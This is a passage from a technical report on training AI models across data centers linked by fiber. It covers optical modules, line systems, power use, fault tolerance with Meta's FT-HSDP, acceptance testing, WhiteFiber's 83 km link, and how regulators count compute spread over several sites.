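| ZR+ | 450 to over 1,000 km at 800 Gb/s | 400 Gb/s to 1.6 Tb/s | About 28 W at 800 Gb/s, 32 to 40 W at 1.6 Tb/s |
| Long-haul systems | Thousands of km | Depends on distance | Higher, in separate equipment |

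Coherent-lite modules suit a large campus. Marvell (2024) announced Aquila, a processor for coherent-lite modules that operate in the O-band. Fiber causes little dispersion in this band, so the processor has less to correct and can be simpler. Counterpoint Research describes ZR as overkill at these distances and expects coherent-lite sales to reach millions of units, compared with hundreds of thousands a year for ZR and ZR+. Meta's Llama 4 buildings, at most 17 km apart, were within coherent-lite range.

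ZR modules plug directly into a router and follow a standard from the OIF, an industry group for optical networking. OIF (2024) specifies 800ZR for links of 80 to 120 km with amplifiers only at the ends. The example's 100 km link fits, but with only 20 km to spare. If a backup route between the same two sites were 130 km long, the operator would need ZR+ modules on that route.

Long-haul systems put larger, more powerful transmitters in separate equipment, which uses space and electricity but carries more data over difficult routes. However, CableLabs (2026), a research group funded by cable operators, reports that standard ZR and ZR+ modules are displacing these proprietary systems between data centers.

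A common standard also lets an operator buy from several suppliers. Marvell, Lumentum and Coherent showed their 800-gigabit modules working together over up to 500 km (Marvell, 2024). In March 2026, the OIF connected 800ZR modules from different suppliers in many combinations and measured how much performance each pairing lost (OIF, 2026). The next-generation standard, 1600ZR, dates from September 2026 and has a reach of up to 120 km (Semiconductor Today, *OIF releases critical 1600ZR Coherent Interface IA, doubling capacity per wavelength*, 2026).

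### Marvell's modules and its long-distance plan

Marvell makes coherent processors and other module components, and it sells complete modules under the name COLORZ. Berger's slides summarize four generations:

| Module | Year | Reach | Power per 100 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLORZ 100 | 2017 | 80 km | 4.5 W |
| COLORZ 400 | 2020 | 120 to 300 km | 4.5 W |
| COLORZ 800 | 2024 | 120 to 1,000 km | About 3.5 W |
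| COLORZ 1600 | 2026 | 120 to 1,000 km | Under 2 W |

The first of these used PAM4 and could reach 80 km because it sent data much more slowly, which makes dispersion easier to manage. The last figure is a design goal for a product that Marvell had not yet begun sampling. Nokia, which makes competing modules, gives a general target of 38 to 40 watts for 1.6-terabit ZR+ modules, while Marvell's figure implies less than 32.

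In March, Marvell (2026) announced the COLORZ 1600, a module that uses a new processor called Electra. Marvell says the module will carry 1.6 terabits per second over as much as 1,000 km. A second processor, Libra, is for a new version of the COLORZ 800 that should reach 1,000 km at 800 gigabits per second, 2,000 km at 600 and 3,000 km at 400. The distances at 800 and 600 gigabits per second are about twice Juniper's. Both processors encrypt data with MACsec inside the module and work in the C-band and the L-band. Cignal AI (2026), an analyst firm, says Libra also fills a gap in Marvell's 800-gigabit range by supporting OpenROADM, another standard that lets equipment from different suppliers work together.

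Libra provides a way to check Matt Murphy's June 2026 plan for linking data centers thousands of kilometers apart. At 3,000 km, each module would run at 400 gigabits per second. To keep the example link's capacity, the operator would need 695 fiber pairs and twice as many modules. With amplifiers every 100 km, the route would need 29 amplifier sites. A round trip would take 30 milliseconds. Marvell's modules could make the connection, but few operators would pay for petabits per second over that distance.

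Little of the long-distance hardware was ready when Murphy spoke. Tom's Hardware listed the COLORZ 1600 among products that already allow such connections, but noted that it would only start sampling later in the year. According to Marvell (2026), the company started sampling four shorter-range processors, including a new member of the Aquila family, in the first quarter. It planned to sample Electra, Libra and the modules that use them in the second half of 2026, but does not appear to have announced that it has begun.

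Sampling gives customers parts to test, and volume production usually starts months later. Marvell describes its earlier 800-gigabit ZR modules as in production deployment, without naming customers or quantities. An operator building the example link in late 2026 would therefore use 800-gigabit modules.

### Line systems from Cisco and Ciena

Cisco's 800-gigabit modules have much the same advertised reach as Marvell's, up to 120 km for ZR and over 1,000 km for ZR+. The main difference is that Cisco also sells the router, built on Cisco's P200 chip, and the line system, so an operator can buy everything from one company. The line system is the equipment that combines the wavelengths, amplifies the light and separates the wavelengths at the far end.

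Traditional line systems were designed for a few fiber pairs, and the example needs hundreds. Cisco's Open Transport 3000 puts the amplifiers for several pairs, which Cisco calls rails, on a single card. Cisco says this reduces power by 75% and rack space by 80% per rail. It does not give the power in watts or name the older system it used for comparison, so a buyer can't yet use these percentages to plan an amplifier site.

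Ciena, which makes optical network equipment, divides its designs by whether the route needs amplifiers along the way. Ciena's Brodie Gage calls the two kinds near and far scale-across.

For near links, customers told Ciena to avoid intermediate amplifier sites "at all costs", so its design covers the whole distance in a single span, using Raman amplification to extend the reach. A Raman amplifier sends strong laser light into the fiber to strengthen the signal as it travels. The system uses both the C-band and L-band and can switch to another fiber path after a failure.

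The example would be a near link. Ciena's equipment for each end of a protected connection takes six units of rack height. If each set serves one fiber pair, the example's 174 pairs would need about 25 racks at each site. Protecting every pair would take another 174 pairs along a separate route.

Long-distance links need amplifier sites along the route. According to Gage, traditional equipment handled one fiber pair per chassis, so with 348 pairs, each site on a 1,000 km route would need 348 chassis. Ciena's Hyper-Rail system increases the density about tenfold, which would reduce that to about 35 and could let the operator avoid adding buildings at each site. In return for the extra equipment, the operator gets a wider choice of data center locations and some protection against outages, because data centers in different regions are less likely to fail together.

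Cisco, Ciena and Nokia account for about 90% of optical transport systems for cloud companies, according to an estimate by Jimmy Yu of the analyst firm Dell'Oro, quoted in Fierce Network's *Cisco debuts optical line system, pluggables to reduce power and footprint* (2026). TelecomDrive (2026) reports Yu's forecast that demand for optical equipment built to link data centers will nearly double in five years, or grow about 15% a year. That growth is modest compared with the tenfold increase in fiber density that Ciena is offering, so Yu may expect only a few companies to build links this large.

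### How much power the optics use

At 28 watts each, the 22,222 modules at the two ends of the example link would draw 622 kilowatts. Amplifier power is harder to estimate because neither Cisco nor Ciena gives it in watts. The table uses an illustrative 100 watts for each of the 348 fiber pairs at every location.

| Part | 100 km, single span | 1,000 km, nine amplifier sites |
|---|---|---|
| Modules | 622 kW | 622 kW |
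| Amplifiers at the two ends | 70 kW | 70 kW |
| Amplifiers along the route | None | 313 kW |
| Total | 692 kW | 1,005 kW |
| Compared with 202 MW of computing equipment | 0.34% | 0.50% |

The optics on the 100 km link would use as much power as about 340 of the 100,000 accelerators. The 1,000 km link would use less than 1% of the computing load even if its amplifiers needed three times the assumed power. The routers would add to the power use, but electricity is a poor reason to reject splitting the cluster between sites.

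Saving power is also a weak reason to wait for faster modules. The example would need 11,111 modules running at 1.6 terabits per second, counting both ends. They would draw about 356 kilowatts at Marvell's figure or 444 kilowatts at the top of Nokia's range, which would save roughly 0.1% of the cluster's power. Halving the number of modules and router ports would help more.

Power is a more serious constraint along the route. Each of the nine amplifier sites would need about 35 kilowatts, a quarter of the power of one GB200 rack. That load is minor for a data center, but an amplifier site may be a small hut beside a rural road, with a modest electricity supply and little room for cooling. A 75% reduction like the one Cisco advertises would save little of the cluster's total power but would help at the amplifier sites by cutting each one's load to about 9 kilowatts.

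### Fiber routes and scarce lasers

The 348 fiber pairs in the example contain 696 fibers. Manufacturers sell cables with several thousand fibers, so one new cable could hold them all. Leasing is harder, because many existing long-distance cables contain only a few hundred fibers, and other customers already use some of those.

The fiber can cost far less than the optical modules. Epoch AI estimates $290 million for 4,800 km, or about $60,000 per kilometer. At that rate, the fiber in the example would cost $6 million, while the modules would cost $111 million at an illustrative $5,000 each. Digging in a city can cost many times Epoch AI's average, but the route would still cost less than the modules at ten times that rate.

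Delay is a bigger risk than cost when building a new fiber route. The route crosses roads, railways, rivers and private land, and one refusal of access can force a detour. The detour adds delay and can push a 100 km route past ZR's 120 km limit. A 1,000 km link also needs land, electricity and permits for each amplifier site. If an operator applies for permits only after construction has started on both data centers, the accelerators may be ready long before the fiber.

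Module shortages can also cause delays. Counterpoint Research measures the market in hundreds of thousands of modules a year. At 500,000 a year, the example's 22,222 modules would take more than 4% of it. Gage adds that customers need tens of thousands of connections in a short time and often cannot turn on a network until all of its capacity is in place, so a shortage of a few hundred modules could leave the rest idle.

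The laser is the part most likely to run short. Hsiao (2026), in *Marvell pays up for Lumentum, 33 times forward earnings, to match Broadcom*, describes indium phosphide lasers as among the scarcest components in AI data-center networking. Silicon emits light very poorly, so even modules that use silicon for most of their optics need a laser made from another material. As operators replace copper with optics inside the data center, short-range links will compete with long-range ones for manufacturing capacity.

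Marvell responded by agreeing to buy Lumentum, a major laser manufacturer, for $115 billion in stock. According to Semiconductor Today's *Marvell to acquire Lumentum for $115bn, expanding total addressable market to $550bn*, the companies expect to close the deal in the first half of 2028, if shareholders and regulators approve. The deal will therefore do little for links that operators build in the next year. The companies' reasons for it also center on connections within racks and chip packages, so long-distance modules may not get priority for the lasers.

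### Hollow-core fiber

Hollow-core fiber reduces the time light takes to travel between sites, which better modules cannot do. It guides light through a channel of air or gas surrounded by thin glass tubes. Light in the channel travels at almost its speed in a vacuum, taking about 3.3 microseconds per kilometer instead of the 5 it takes in solid glass. The example's round trip would fall from 1 millisecond to 0.67, and a 1,000 km round trip from 10 milliseconds to 6.7.

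For exact data parallelism, saving a third of a millisecond in a 20-second step makes no practical difference. Splitting individual layers between the sites would still be impractical, since the delay would fall only from 200 to 133 milliseconds per microbatch. Congestion control would benefit more, because feedback would arrive a third sooner and a router would need 67 MB of headroom per port instead of 100 MB.

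Hollow-core fiber could be most useful when a company chooses its sites. With the same limit on delay, the second site could be 50% farther away, which more than doubles the area where the company can look for land and power.

Hollow-core fiber may reduce the number of amplifier sites. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and the University of Southampton reported a hollow-core fiber that lost 0.091 decibels per kilometer, less than half the loss of standard fiber. About 12% of the light would remain after 100 km, compared with 1% in standard fiber. If manufacturers could match that result in long cables, amplifiers could be roughly 200 km apart.

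Microsoft, the most prominent user of hollow-core fiber so far, bought the manufacturer Lumenisity in 2022. In November 2024 it announced plans to install 15,000 km of the fiber in its Azure network within two years. That would be enough for a few fiber pairs between Wisconsin and Atlanta, but the example's 348 pairs over 100 km would need 69,600 km of individual fiber. Hollow-core fiber also costs much more than ordinary fiber and is harder to join. An operator could install a few pairs for the most delay-sensitive traffic and send gradients through ordinary fiber.

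## Keeping a multi-site job running and testing it

A training job on 100,000 accelerators can expect an interruption about every half hour. Lee and colleagues report that Meta's training runs for Muse Wonder averaged about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions, and that firmware fixes and other changes have since raised the figure to more than 54,000. Dividing by the number of GPUs gives the average time between stops:

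47,000 GPU-hours / 100,000 GPUs = 0.47 hours, or about 28 minutes

54,000 GPU-hours / 100,000 GPUs = 0.54 hours, or about 32 minutes

At either rate, a GPU working alone would run for more than five years before it stopped. But in an ordinary synchronous job, all the GPUs wait when any one fails.

### How restarts and checkpoints determine goodput

Goodput is the share of a job's running time that produces useful training progress. Meta achieved goodput of more than 85% in pre-training and more than 90% in reinforcement learning for Muse Wonder.

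Each interruption costs the time to restart plus any work that the job has to repeat. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, which holds the model's parameters and the optimizer's records, and a restarted job resumes from the latest one. If failures come at random moments, the job repeats half a checkpoint interval on average:

goodput ≈ 1 − (R + C/2) / T − s / C

Here T is the time between interruptions, R is the restart time, C is the time between checkpoints, and s is how long training pauses to save each one. The table uses T = 28 minutes and ignores s:

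| Restart time | Checkpoint every 2 minutes | Every 5 minutes | Every 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| 3 minutes | 86% | 80% | 72% |
| 10 minutes | 61% | 56% | 47% |

To reach a goodput of 85%, a job on 100,000 GPUs can lose about 4 minutes per interruption to restarting and repeating work. A job half that size can lose about 8 minutes at the same goodput, so a goodput figure is hard to interpret without the number of GPUs.

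Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work repeated after a failure but adds pauses. The best interval between saves is √(2 × s × T), where s is the length of each pause and T is the average time between failures. If each save paused training for 5 seconds, the best interval would be a little over 2 minutes, and saving and repeated work would together take up about 8% of the time. To spend 85% of the time on new training, the operator would then have to restart the job in about 2 minutes after each failure.

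### What a second site adds

Splitting a cluster between sites adds a link that can break, though it does not make the accelerators fail more often. In a 32,000-GPU job that Salpekar and colleagues analyzed, network switches and cables caused 5.3% of interruptions, compared with 22.9% for the GPUs' memory. Cables inside a data center are fairly well protected, but a 100 km route may run beside roads, where an excavator can cut it. If one cable holds all 348 fiber pairs of the example link, a single cut disconnects the sites completely.

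If repairing a fiber cut takes eight hours and neither site can train in the meantime, one cut would use up 0.3% of a 100-day run, far less than the 15% lost at a goodput of 85%. If the accelerators cost $65,000 each, including their data centers, and last five years, those eight hours are worth about $1.2 million. A separate backup route would cost about $6 million at Epoch AI's average price for fiber, before counting amplifiers, so it would pay for itself only after about five cuts.

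Both sites could keep training during a cut, but they would produce two different models, so software has to choose one side to continue. Systems that track a job's members usually require a majority of their own servers to agree. If each site has half of those servers, neither side has a majority. Operators can avoid this by putting one more server at a third location, with separate connections to both sites.

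Losing a whole site, as in a power failure, halves the example cluster. With data parallelism between the sites, the surviving site still has ten complete copies of the model and can continue at half speed. With a pipeline across the link, the surviving site has only some of the layers and must load the rest from a checkpoint, so operators need checkpoints at both sites. A checkpoint of the example model takes up 12 TB at three four-byte numbers per parameter, and even a link of 1 terabit per second could copy it in 96 seconds.

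A slow machine can be harder to deal with than a failed one, because the job keeps running while accelerators 100 km away wait at every step. Salpekar and colleagues describe a tool that gathers records of each GPU's collective operations every 5 to 20 seconds. The GPU that spends the least time in these operations is usually the slow one, because it joins last, after the others have started waiting. If the job stops completely, the tool traces which GPUs are waiting for which others until it finds the source.

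In a test with about 1,500 deliberate failures, the tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time. It mostly missed when it could not tell whether the sender or the receiver was at fault. If those two servers are at different sites, technicians could be sent to the wrong city. The link between the sites could also be the cause. The test jobs were also small, with only hundreds of GPUs each.

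A second site does not protect a job from hardware that silently calculates wrong results. An all-reduce adds a bad gradient to the total, so the model copies at both sites make the same faulty update. The operator then has to return to a checkpoint from before the error. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to just seven machines, and some of the investigations took days.

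### How FT-HSDP keeps the other copies training

With 32,000 GPUs, Meta could restart the whole job after each failure and still spend 95% to 97% of its time training. For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures at 18 minutes and each restart at up to 10 minutes. A 10-minute restart leaves 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%.

Restarts take longer at this size partly because the communication library has to reconnect all the GPUs. Reconnecting took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Finding replacement GPUs can take another five minutes unless the operator keeps spares ready. The first step after a restart can also take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds.

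The 44% figure is too high because it leaves out repeated work. Eight minutes is enough for only 24 steps, and Meta normally saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, so a job that always restarted from a checkpoint would make very little progress. If the job saved a checkpoint every ten steps, it would still repeat 100 seconds of work per failure, and goodput would be about 35%.

Meta's alternative is Fault Tolerant Hybrid-Shared Data Parallelism (FT-HSDP). Each copy of the model stays within one zone or building, and if one of its GPUs fails, that copy drops out while the others continue. Recovery works as follows:

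1. The other copies wait for the missing gradients and treat the copy as failed after 60 seconds, about three normal steps.
2. Within each remaining copy, one GPU checks whether all the others completed the exchange. If they did, the copy updates its parameters. If not, it discards the gradients and tries the step again.
3. The remaining copies form a new all-reduce group and continue training.
4. Meanwhile, the failed copy gets replacement GPUs and restarts. All the copies report their step numbers to a shared service, which shows which ones are up to date.
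5. While the healthy copies train step n, the returning copy fetches the parameters and optimizer records from the end of step n − 1. It gets them directly from the memory of machines in the healthy copies.
6. At the end of step n, the returning copy contributes a gradient of zero. It receives the same total as the others, makes the same update and trains normally from the next step.

In the earlier all-reduce example, the accelerators held 3, 5, 1 and 7. If the last one were returning from a failure, it would contribute 0 instead of 7, and all four would receive 9. The returning copy catches up without repeating the steps it missed, and the others can keep training while it loads the model. It also resumes its own training data where it left off, so it doesn't skip or repeat any text.

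NCCL cannot easily change the members of a group during a job, so Meta wrote its own all-reduce for exchanging data between copies of the model. CPUs manage which members are in the group, while GPUs move the data. For messages of 256 MB to 1 GB between zones, the bandwidth of Meta's all-reduce ranged from 7% below NCCL's to 3% above.

Meta's all-reduce limits the data in flight to a set number of 8 MB pieces. In the example, an accelerator needs about 22 MB in flight to use its share of the 100 km link, so the operator would have to allow at least three pieces.

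### Testing FT-HSDP on 98,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues tested FT-HSDP on about 98,000 H100s in four buildings. They trained 12 copies of a model with several trillion parameters, each on 8,192 GPUs. When they shut down one copy, the job stalled for about three minutes, then continued with 11 copies at the same speed per GPU. When the twelfth returned, the next step took two minutes, about 100 seconds longer than normal.

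They estimate that FT-HSDP raises goodput from 44% to 80%. The calculation assumes a ten-minute repair, with all the copies stalled for the first three minutes and 11 of the 12 training for the other seven:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

This appears to omit the 100-second delay when the copy returns, which would lower the result to about 71%. But about half of the three-minute stall came from two problems that Meta has since solved: a system that smooths changes in power use and a software bug. Meta had not repeated the test with these fixes. The table includes the 100-second delay and shows how the benefit depends on the failure rate:

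| Method | Failure every 18 minutes | Every 28 minutes | Every 32 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the whole job | 44% | 65% | 69% |
| FT-HSDP as tested | 71% | 81% | 84% |
| FT-HSDP with a 1.5-minute stall | 78% | 86% | 88% |

FT-HSDP is clearly better in every case, but its gain falls from 27 percentage points at 18 minutes to 15 at 32 minutes, so more reliable hardware reduces the need for it. The first row again leaves out repeated work.

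The effect on the finished model is less certain because Meta ran the full-size test only once, and briefly. Salpekar and colleagues tested accuracy on 256 GPUs instead, training mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens of text. They removed up to three copies at once, for as long as 4,000 steps. The loss fluctuated after failures, but the final loss and the scores on coding, reasoning, math and general text were about the same as in ordinary training.

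Reducing the learning rate while copies were missing made the fluctuations smaller. The best rule multiplied the rate by the square root of the share of copies still working. With 11 of 12 copies working, this lowers the rate by about 4%.

This is good evidence that a few missing copies do little harm, although the models were far smaller than the one in the example. Losing a site, however, would remove ten of the example's 20 copies at once. The 98,000-GPU test also didn't include a broken link, and its buildings were close together. FT-HSDP should suit two distant sites because its copies exchange only gradients, but an operator would have to test its recovery over the actual link.

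### How to test a link before relying on it

An acceptance test should begin with the network alone and work up to a full training job, so that engineers can tell where a problem starts. At Cisco's Zeus AI Lab, engineers first measure raw RDMA throughput with PerfTest, then collective operations with NCCL's benchmarks, and finally whole jobs with MLPerf, a standard set of AI benchmarks. They measure performance before and after tuning, over distances from 100 meters to hundreds of kilometers.

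Cisco also tests the front-end and accelerator networks separately, since front-end traffic can tolerate more oversubscription. The test program is sensible, but Cisco does not appear to have published any measurements from it by early December 2026, so it is not yet evidence of how Cisco's equipment performs.

Li and colleagues varied the conditions on Meta's test cluster by using spools of fiber to add distance and shutting down links to raise oversubscription. With all 48 links between two clusters working, oversubscription was 1.33:1. Shutting down 32, 40 or 44 of them raised it to 4:1, 8:1 or 16:1. Limiting the speed of ports in software doesn't work, because the equipment at the other end detects the mismatch and disables the link. The operator of the example link could test 9:1 by shutting down half of its 11,111 ports at each end.

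To test raw RDMA throughput, engineers send data between network cards, first within one site and then across the link. They should record throughput, packet loss and the longest 1% of delays. If a pair of cards is slow only over the long link, it may have too little data in flight. One fast pair does not show that thousands can share the link, so engineers should repeat the test with many pairs at once.

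**Collective operations.** Next, engineers time an all-reduce across both sites, using the real job's message sizes and number of accelerators. This can reveal uneven routing and traffic that crosses the link more often than necessary, but it can miss competition for the GPU itself. NCCL's all-reduce occupies four of an H100's 132 processing units, which makes no difference in a benchmark but can slow a job that is computing at the same time.

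**Training a whole model.** Finally, engineers train the same model on the same number of accelerators, first at one site and then at two. Cisco measures how long the job takes and how many tokens it processes per second. Operators should also run their own model, because its size and layout determine what data crosses the link.

Even this test can miss failures that are rare or appear only at full size. With one interruption every 47,000 GPU-hours, a test on 144 GPUs would run for two weeks on average before the first one. Meta found some problems that appear at large scale by running its control software on CPUs with simulated GPUs. At a simulated 100,000 GPUs, the copies took nine seconds to agree on which of them were healthy. Engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready, and the real cluster later took the same time.

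At each stage, engineers should also disconnect parts of the link while traffic is running. They can start with one port, then a group of ports, and finally the whole main route. During the training test, they should also shut down one site and slow one machine.

With FT-HSDP's settings, traffic has to move to a backup route well within 60 seconds, or the software will drop every copy at the other site. A link that passes every speed test can still take too long to switch. Engineers should time the recovery too, since Meta's job stalled a second time when the missing copy came back.

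### WhiteFiber's trial over 83 km

WhiteFiber, which rents out GPUs, has linked two data centers 83 km apart, close to the example's 100 km. DriveNets' *Scale-across AI* (2026) gives the location as Georgia. WhiteFiber (2026) reported in July that the link carried 111.2 terabits per second with a guaranteed round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. The minimum for that distance is 0.83 milliseconds, so the equipment added very little delay.

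WhiteFiber began selling the service as Continuum on 6 October, with a capacity of 136 terabits per second over 12 strands of fiber (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). That figure is believable if the strands form six pairs, because each pair would then carry about 23 terabits per second in each direction, and 800-gigabit modules can send 25.6 terabits per second over one pair in the C-band.

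The link has about 1.5% of the example link's capacity. It could still send the example model's gradients in 0.12 seconds, but it would suit a much smaller cluster. A group of 340 GPUs could fill it if each sent 400 gigabits per second, a common speed for H200s.

The evidence about training is weaker. Haim writes in *Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment* that throughput "stayed close to same-site levels" in tests of pre-training, fine-tuning and a layout with especially heavy communication. Haim works for DriveNets, which supplied the network. The comparison used one rack of GPUs at each site, according to the company's July announcement (DriveNets, 2026).

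One rack cannot come close to filling such a link, since even 64 H200s sending at full speed would use less than a fifth of its capacity. The test is therefore useful evidence about delay but provides little about congestion when the link is full. DriveNets describes the network as proven at production scale rather than in a lab, while WhiteFiber, in an announcement the same month, called the work "R&D testing" and said the commercial launch would come later.

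The two DriveNets accounts also differ on how the network works. The July announcement says that the company's scheduled fabric extends between sites. Haim says that it can't extend over a long link, and that deep-buffer switches at the edge of each site instead handle the traffic and spread each RDMA connection over the available paths. His account is more detailed, but a buyer should confirm it before planning around either design.

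Lagonsin reports that WhiteFiber says work can continue if one site goes offline. StorageReview's *WhiteFiber's Project Redwood Links Two H200 Clusters Into One 111.2 Tbps Supercluster* adds that the fiber is redundant and carries storage traffic. Redundant fiber protects against a cut cable, but surviving the loss of a site also depends on the training software and where it keeps its data. WhiteFiber's July results cover only bandwidth and delay, so a customer should ask to see a site shut down during a training job.

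### Questions to ask about a supplier's figures

A supplier describing a test should give the fiber length and the measured round-trip time, because the route between two sites 83 km apart in a straight line could be much longer. A buyer should also ask whether the test used a real route. HPE Juniper Networking's *Training over 50km 800GE links with PTX routers* (2025) describes a test on a 50 km spool of fiber, which reproduces the delay but not the risks to a cable laid beside a road.

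The fairest baseline for a multi-site test is the same accelerators and software running at one site. NVIDIA used this baseline in its 1,000 km training test, but in its 10 km test it compared against Ethernet equipment that it did not name.

**How large were the messages?** Delay wastes a smaller share of bandwidth when messages are large. If an accelerator in the example has 178 gigabits per second and each transfer also waits for one round trip, it will use about 98% of that bandwidth with 1 GB messages, 64% with 40 MB and 4% with 1 MB. The example job sends 40 MB per accelerator, so a supplier's best result with 1 GB messages could greatly overstate the speed the job would get.

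**How many accelerators took part?** HPE Juniper Networking used four GPUs, which could send at most 800 gigabits per second in each direction. A test of that size can show how distance affects a few connections, but not how thousands share a link. The supplier should also say how full the link was.

Buyers need test results for both individual network operations and whole jobs. A faster all-reduce may barely shorten a training step, and a job that communicates very little will run well even on a poor network. Buyers should also ask whether the whole-job figure includes interruptions. A job that runs at 96% of single-site speed between failures, with a goodput of 80%, delivers only 77% of what the same accelerators could do at one site without any failures.

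## Counting and overseeing compute spread over several sites

Outsiders can measure a developer's computing power by estimating each site's capacity, in operations per second, from its power supply, permits and satellite images, or by asking the developer how many operations a training run took in total. Splitting the run between sites doesn't change that total, but it can make the capacity available for the run look smaller than it is.

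### Counting by site

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group finds and measures the sites in its ranking. Its researchers start with news, company statements and earlier work, then look for the buildings in satellite images. Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Air-quality permits often list the generators and their capacity.

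The researchers estimate cooling capacity from the type of equipment and the number and size of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. Two more steps give the number of chips:

IT power = cooling capacity / cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 accounts for the power used by other equipment in and around the servers. Each site in the example has about 101 megawatts of IT power. If its GPUs are rated at 1.2 kilowatts each, the formula gives about 48,000 GPUs, close to the true 50,000. If the power estimate were off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the result could range from 35,000 to 68,000.

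Epoch AI's researchers made a larger mistake at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, where they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI warns that many data centers under 100 megawatts are missing. Splitting a cluster can therefore put its sites in the size range that outsiders know least about. If the example cluster were divided among three sites instead of two, each would have only 67 megawatts of IT power.

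Even when a site's capacity is well measured, its user may be unknown, because contracts for renting compute are often secret. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Omaha data center has the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, but its listing of Google DeepMind as the user is speculative. Other groups track sites by satellite too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research company SemiAnalysis has a similar model, which it sells to businesses instead of publishing.

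### Counting by training run

The European Commission (2025) gives developers two ways to estimate training compute, one based on hardware and the other on the model's architecture. In their simplest form, the calculations are:

operations = number of accelerators × peak speed × utilization × time

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

If the example cluster consists of H100s, each can do 990 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit format. Running at 30% of that speed for 100 days, the cluster would do about 2.6 × 10^26 operations. The second formula gives the same total for training a trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token on 43 trillion tokens. Neither calculation depends on where the accelerators are.

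PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* adds that developers must count the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. The count therefore includes work that companies can easily do at a second site.

With this method, outsiders mostly have to trust the developer's figures, though chip counts for each site provide a partial check. If a developer reported 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 100 days but its largest site held 50,000 H100s, it must have used more than one site or run its chips at twice the assumed utilization.

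### One job recorded as two clusters

The sites in the example are much farther apart than the roughly 10 km Epoch AI allows within one data center, so they would appear as two entries of 50,000 accelerators each. A reader who took either entry as the limit for one job would underestimate that limit by a factor of two, which is more than the usual error in Epoch AI's power estimates.

The same problem affects the ranking of real companies. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is first by computing power, with the equivalent of 1.11 million H100s, and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta is fourth, with 769,000. Counting the linked Wisconsin campus too would put Microsoft first, and would be the right way to measure the capacity it might use for one job.

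Adding up the capacity of all the sites a company owns can overstate what is available for one job, since many of the accelerators are serving users or running other experiments. The total can also be too low if the company rents capacity from others. A sensible estimate is therefore a range, from the company's largest single site to all the linked sites it owns or rents.

Knowing the link capacity does little to narrow that range, because even exact training needs only a tiny fraction of a petabit link. A petabit link is good evidence that a company plans to use two sites together, but a company without one may still be able to do so.

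### Rules based on total training compute

Under *Article 51* of its AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. Such a model falls under the Act's rules for systemic risk. The test does not depend on where the training took place or how fast the network was. The Commission can change the threshold as technology develops.

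With H100s at 30% utilization, the example cluster would pass 10^25 operations in about four days, and one of its sites alone would take eight. Splitting the job between sites doesn't affect whether the rule applies.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. The Commission gained full powers to enforce them in August 2026.

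In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a similar threshold of 10^26 operations for reporting a model, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### Rules based on clusters and facilities

Executive Order 14110 also required companies to report large clusters, including their location and computing power. The text in the Federal Register (2023) defined such a cluster by three conditions:

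- its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter"
- networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected them, directly or through other machines
- it had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

An H100 can do 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second in eight-bit formats, so 50,000 of them fall 1% short of the threshold, while 100,000 have nearly twice the required capacity. Because of the order's first condition, a company with all 100,000 H100s in one data center would have had to report the cluster, but a company with half of them 100 km away would not.

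This result depends on the chip and on how regulators count. NVIDIA often advertises speeds that assume sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic, and those figures would put each site well over the threshold. The GPUs in current GB200 racks are about two and a half times as fast as H100s in eight-bit formats, so 50,000 of them would exceed the threshold even without sparsity. The company would then have reported both sites, but as two clusters.

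In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the order. The proposed rule dropped the requirement that machines be in a single data center. The version in the Federal Register (2024) covered machines connected at more than 300 gigabits per second, with a capacity of more than 10^20 operations per second "without sparsity". Companies would have reported every quarter on current activities and plans for the next six months, then answered follow-up questions within 30 days.

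The example would probably have counted as one cluster under that rule, since its link is thousands of times faster than the minimum. But the proposed regulation used the phrase "data center networking", and a company could argue that a 100 km link is a wide-area connection instead. The proposal relied on the revoked order, so it is now mainly useful as a model for drafting a better definition.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, proposes an international treaty with much lower limits. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes monitoring training runs above 10^22 operations and banning those above 10^24, or above 10^23 for further training of existing models. The example cluster would pass 10^24 operations in just over nine hours.

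The treaty would also cover clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. *Article II*, a set of draft definitions from If Anyone Builds It, counts chips as one cluster if they meet any of three tests: they are in the same place, they have more than 25 gigabits per second of total bandwidth between machines, or they are "networked to perform workloads together". The last test is the most useful for distributed training because it applies at any distance or connection speed. However, to apply it, an inspector would need to know what the chips were doing, which is harder to establish than where they are.

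A low limit also applies to far more owners. The Commerce Department expected no more than 15 companies to exceed its thresholds in 2024, while MIRI's limit would apply even to a single GB200 rack.

The table applies each test to the example with 100,000 H100s.

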